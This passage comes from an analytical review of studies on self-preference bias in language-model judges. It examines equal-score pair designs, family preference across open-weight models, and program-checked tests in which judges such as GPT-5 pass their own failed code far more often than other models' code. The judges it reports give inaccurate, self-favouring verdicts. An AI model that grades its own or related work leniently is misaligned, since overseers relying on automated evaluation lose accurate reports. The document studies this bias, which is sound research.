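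The regression also doesn't control for hard questions. Suppose a judge cannot detect that "Halifax" is wrong, so it rates its own paragraph high and people rate it low. Other models' low-rated answers are spread over many questions, and on most of those the judge can detect the mistake. Among answers with equally low human ratings, the judge therefore rates its own higher, and γ_j is positive without any self-preference. A better regression would compare the judge's answer only with answers to the same question that people rated equally, much as the matched control does.

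### Pairs with equal scores

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* compares answers to the same question. Twenty models answered 100 requests from AlpacaEval, and two benchmark models scored the answers on a ten-point scale. Each judge then compared its own answers with other models' answers that had scored within 0.25 points of them. A vote counted for the judge's own answer only if the judge chose it both when it was shown first and when it was shown second.

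The researchers compared this rate with a baseline from pairs of other models' answers. In each pair, the two answers and the judge's own answer to the same question had similar scores. One answer in the pair was the "target", and the baseline was the share of pairs in which the judge chose the target in both presentation orders. The bias is the own-answer rate minus the baseline.

| Judge | Own answer chosen in both orders | Baseline | Bias (points) |
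|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Noise alone would not produce these differences. A judge that flips a coin chooses its own answer in both orders for 25% of pairs and the target in both orders for another 25%, so its bias is zero. A judge that always picks the first answer never chooses the same answer in both orders, so its bias is also zero. The design therefore controls for a judge's general unreliability. It also limits the effect of difficulty, because both comparisons use the same questions and similar scores.

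But the baseline does not remove a judge's preference for long answers or a particular style, although the researchers say it does. It includes every pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the target. When the judge gives a consistent verdict on a pair, one of those two entries counts. The baseline is therefore half the judge's consistency rate, whatever the judge prefers, and cannot exceed 50%. If LongCat-Flash-Chat preferred long answers and also wrote them, its measured bias would be positive even if it had no special preference for its own.

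Eight of the twenty judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. The average bias was only about +2 points. If models had a general tendency to favour themselves, most of the judges would have done so. The results are compatible with the judges sharing a taste in style that the two benchmark models did not. Judges that wrote in the popular style would then seem to favour themselves, and the rest would seem to favour other models.

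Answers with equal scores may still differ in quality. The benchmark models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with each other. Three experts sorted answers into groups of equal quality, and their groups matched the automatic classification for 79.8% of pairs. That agreement is reasonable because the researchers had deliberately chosen close cases, but in some pairs classified as equal, one answer was probably better.

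The researchers also tested whether each judge could recognise a clearly better answer. On 100 pairs with a score gap of at least 2.5 points, 13 of the 20 judges picked the better answer at least 80% of the time. GLM-4.5-Air picked it only 52% of the time, even though its baseline implies that it gave consistent verdicts on about 83% of the equal-score pairs. It seems to have had stable preferences that were largely unrelated to quality as the benchmark models measured it. The study's results by type of task are too unreliable to use. In them, one Qwen3 model has a bias of at least 33 points on each of three task types that make up 86% of the requests, which is incompatible with its overall bias of 12.4.

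### Preference for relatives

Comparing several judges' verdicts on the same answers can show whether a preference is peculiar to one judge. *Who Judges Matters* did this with four families of open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). For each of 194 open-ended prompts, one judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts. According to the paper, no judge graded its own answers, so the study measures preference for answers from other models in the judge's family.

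They describe the average support that judge j gives candidate family c as

P(j, c) = μ + a_j + b_c + γ_jc.

Here μ is the overall average, a_j is the judge's general tendency to give more or less support, b_c is the candidate's general strength, and γ_jc is any extra support that this judge gives this candidate. Each comparison divides one vote between the candidates, so a_j is zero in this design. Family preference can be measured by comparing a judge's support for its relatives with other judges' support for the same answers. With four families, this difference is (4/3)γ_ff for family f, which doesn't depend on the candidate's general strength. Comparing the judge's support for its relatives with its support for other candidates instead gives (4/3)(b_f + γ_ff), which mixes preference with the strength of the relatives' answers.

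| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference within the judge (points) | Difference between judges (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +16.0 | +7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 | +7.6 |

The first method makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. The second method gives them the same lift. The average lift across the four families is 6.7 points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4.

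This result is evidence against strict narcissism as a full explanation. A judge that favours an answer only because it wrote that answer would not favour one from another model in its family. The judge might mistake that model's writing for its own, but then the cause would be resemblance in the text, not authorship. The study's claim that it includes no own answers depends little on which size of model wrote the candidates. Each family had a large and a small model, so whichever size wrote the candidates, judges of the other size never saw their own answers. The lift was 6.7 points with large judges and 4.6 with small ones, or 6.6 when the small judges ran at higher numerical precision on a subset of the prompts.

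Pure noise would not make a judge favour its own family either, but differences in judging skill could produce some of these lifts. An unbiased judge that guesses would give every family about 50%. The other judges gave Yi's answers 42.1%, so a Yi judge that guessed would show a lift of about 8 points, close to the actual 7.6. Qwen's lift could arise if the Qwen judge was better than the others at recognising strong answers, many of which came from its own family. The study's regressions do not separate skill from bias, because they adjust for quality with a single slope for all judges.

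Gemma's result is different because guessing alone cannot explain it. The other judges gave Gemma's answers less than half the vote, and the Gemma judge gave them more than half. Guessing could have raised the share from 45.9% to 50% at most, a lift of 4.1 points, but the 95% interval for Gemma's lift starts at 5.6 points. The Gemma judge must have responded to something in these answers that the other judges valued less.

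The Gemma judge did so despite being very unreliable, naming a different winner in 78.8% of pairs when the answers swapped places. The study shows that random indecision cannot explain a rate that high. If a judge independently picks its preferred answer with probability p in each order, it names different winners with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5, so the Gemma judge must often have chosen by position. Each pair with a reversed verdict counts as a tie. To reach 54.3% overall, the judge must therefore have chosen Gemma's answer in about 70% of the pairs where its verdict was consistent, assuming that reversals were as common in pairs with a Gemma answer as overall.

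Familiarity statistically accounts for much of the family effect. The researchers measured familiarity by the probability each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of each answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for relatives' answers and −1.38 for others', so a typical token in a relative's answer was about twice as probable. When they added this measure to a regression that already included quality, style and length, the coefficient for belonging to the judge's family fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. If two answers would otherwise split the vote evenly, the relative's answer would get 57.4% of the vote under the first coefficient and 52.9% under the second.

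The result shows that judges favour relatives largely where the relatives' text is also more predictable to them, as we would expect if familiarity caused the preference. However, the researchers warn that the 61% is not the share of the effect caused by familiarity. Adding a variable to this type of regression can change the other coefficients even without a causal link, and a judge may assign an answer a high probability for the same reason that it rates the answer highly. The remaining effect may also reflect familiarity, because the first 400 characters may represent a long answer poorly.

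Better quality is a less likely explanation. Two annotators agreed on a verdict for 266 pairs, and 248 of these had matching votes from all four judges. On those pairs, adjusting for the human verdict raised the family coefficient slightly, from 0.370 to 0.382. The annotators often disagreed (κ = 0.48), so the adjustment could still have missed small differences in quality.

### Criteria that a program can check

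A family effect shows that a judge can favour text it did not write, but not whether it favours its own text even more. Pombal and colleagues' checklist study compares the two biases. The error rates underlying the ratios reported earlier from its program-checked tests differ widely.

| Judge and test | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Excess (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
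| GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 38.0% | 1.9% | +36.1 | 20.15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, LiveCodeBench | 77.8% | 57.9% | +19.9 | 1.34 |
| gpt-oss-120B, LiveCodeBench | 19.9% | 3.3% | +16.6 | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, LiveCodeBench | 29.7% | 16.6% | +13.0 | 1.78 |
| Qwen3-235B, LiveCodeBench | 6.3% | 7.6% | −1.3 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5, IFEval | 21.9% | 14.9% | +7.0 | 1.47 |

Llama 4 Maverick has a larger excess than gpt-oss-120B but a much smaller ratio, because it passes most failed answers, whichever model wrote them. Averaged over all twelve judges, the excess was about 11 points on LiveCodeBench and 6 on IFEval. The IFEval figure for GPT-5 is based on only 7 mistakes on 32 failed items.

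Poor judging in this design is more likely to hide self-preference than to create it, because errors made regardless of who wrote the answer pull the ratio towards 1. On IFEval, the small Gemma 3 4B passed 98.6% of its own failed answers and 95.8% of unrelated models' failed answers. Its ratio was therefore 1.03, and even a strong preference for its own answers could hardly have raised it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the same test rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% with low reasoning effort, and its ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.56.

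To check whether difficulty inflates the ratio, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them. In the three groups between 50% and 80% accuracy, GPT-5's ratio was 13.7, 14.7 and 7.4, lower than 20.15 but still far above 1. The ratio for gpt-oss-120B was 4.0 in the easiest of these groups but only 1.1 and 2.0 in the two harder ones, where chance could explain the difference from 1. A weakness of this adjustment is that a program that is hard for the average judge may be easy for GPT-5, which is much more accurate than most of the others. The programs that are hard for GPT-5 in particular are likely to include the ones it wrote wrongly.

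A second check used only the tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed, and compared how often GPT-5 wrongly passed each model's program. GPT-5 passed its own failed programs 7.1 times as often as gpt-oss-120B's, 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 12.3 times as often as Qwen3-235B's. This comparison is close to the matched control, because the judge and the test are the same and both programs fail. A judge that was only worse on hard tests would pass both models' failures at similar rates.

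Each comparison may rest on as few as seven or eight problems, because it used between 209 and 247 failed tests and each problem had about 32 tests. The two programs may also have failed in different ways, so GPT-5 may have misread the task the same way when judging as when writing its own program. Only a comparison of programs with the same bug could distinguish this error from a preference for its own code.

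Pombal and colleagues also report a family ratio, which compares a judge's leniency towards its relatives with its leniency towards unrelated models. GPT-5's family ratio on LiveCodeBench is 11.91, which seems too high. Its only relative in the study is gpt-oss-120B, and across all failed tests GPT-5 passed its own failures 5.49 times as often as that model's. The family ratio should therefore be about 3.7, which is GPT-5's ratio for its own programs (20.15) divided by 5.49. The average of 20.15 and 3.7 is 11.9, so the published figure probably includes GPT-5's own programs.

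On that reading, GPT-5 passed about 38% of its own failures, 7% of its relative's and 2% of unrelated models', so family resemblance explains only a small part of its leniency towards itself. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the ratio was about 1.7 for both its own failures and its relative's, so authorship seems to have added no further leniency.

HealthBench has no program to check the answers, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five models as the oracle label. A judge on this panel will seem to depart from the label less, because its own verdicts help determine the label. The ratio for gpt-oss-120B as a judge was 1.00 when it was on the panel, and 1.26 when the researchers rebuilt the panel without its model family.

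GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points out of 100 higher than expected from the panel's scores and its own general leniency, and Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points higher. The researchers describe a clear pattern of judges favouring themselves, but five of the twelve scored themselves lower than expected. A regression on 211,872 of the verdicts, adjusted for each judge and each conversation, found no overall self-preference because the judges' biases for and against themselves cancelled out.

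Llama models fairly consistently show little or negative self-preference on open-ended tasks. The two Llama 4 judges passed their own failures on HealthBench less often than unrelated models' failures, with ratios of 0.71 and 0.80. Llama 3 8B had a negative self-bias in the human-rated study, Llama-3.3-70B chose its own answers less often than the baseline in the equal-score study, and Llama had the smallest family lift. On other tasks, however, Llama-3.3-70B had an excess of 23.3 points on MMLU in Roytburg and colleagues' matched control, and Llama 4 Maverick favoured its own faulty programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also favoured its own faulty programs but not its own open-ended answers. The same model can therefore favour itself on one kind of task and not on another, which suggests that self-preference is not a fixed trait of the model.
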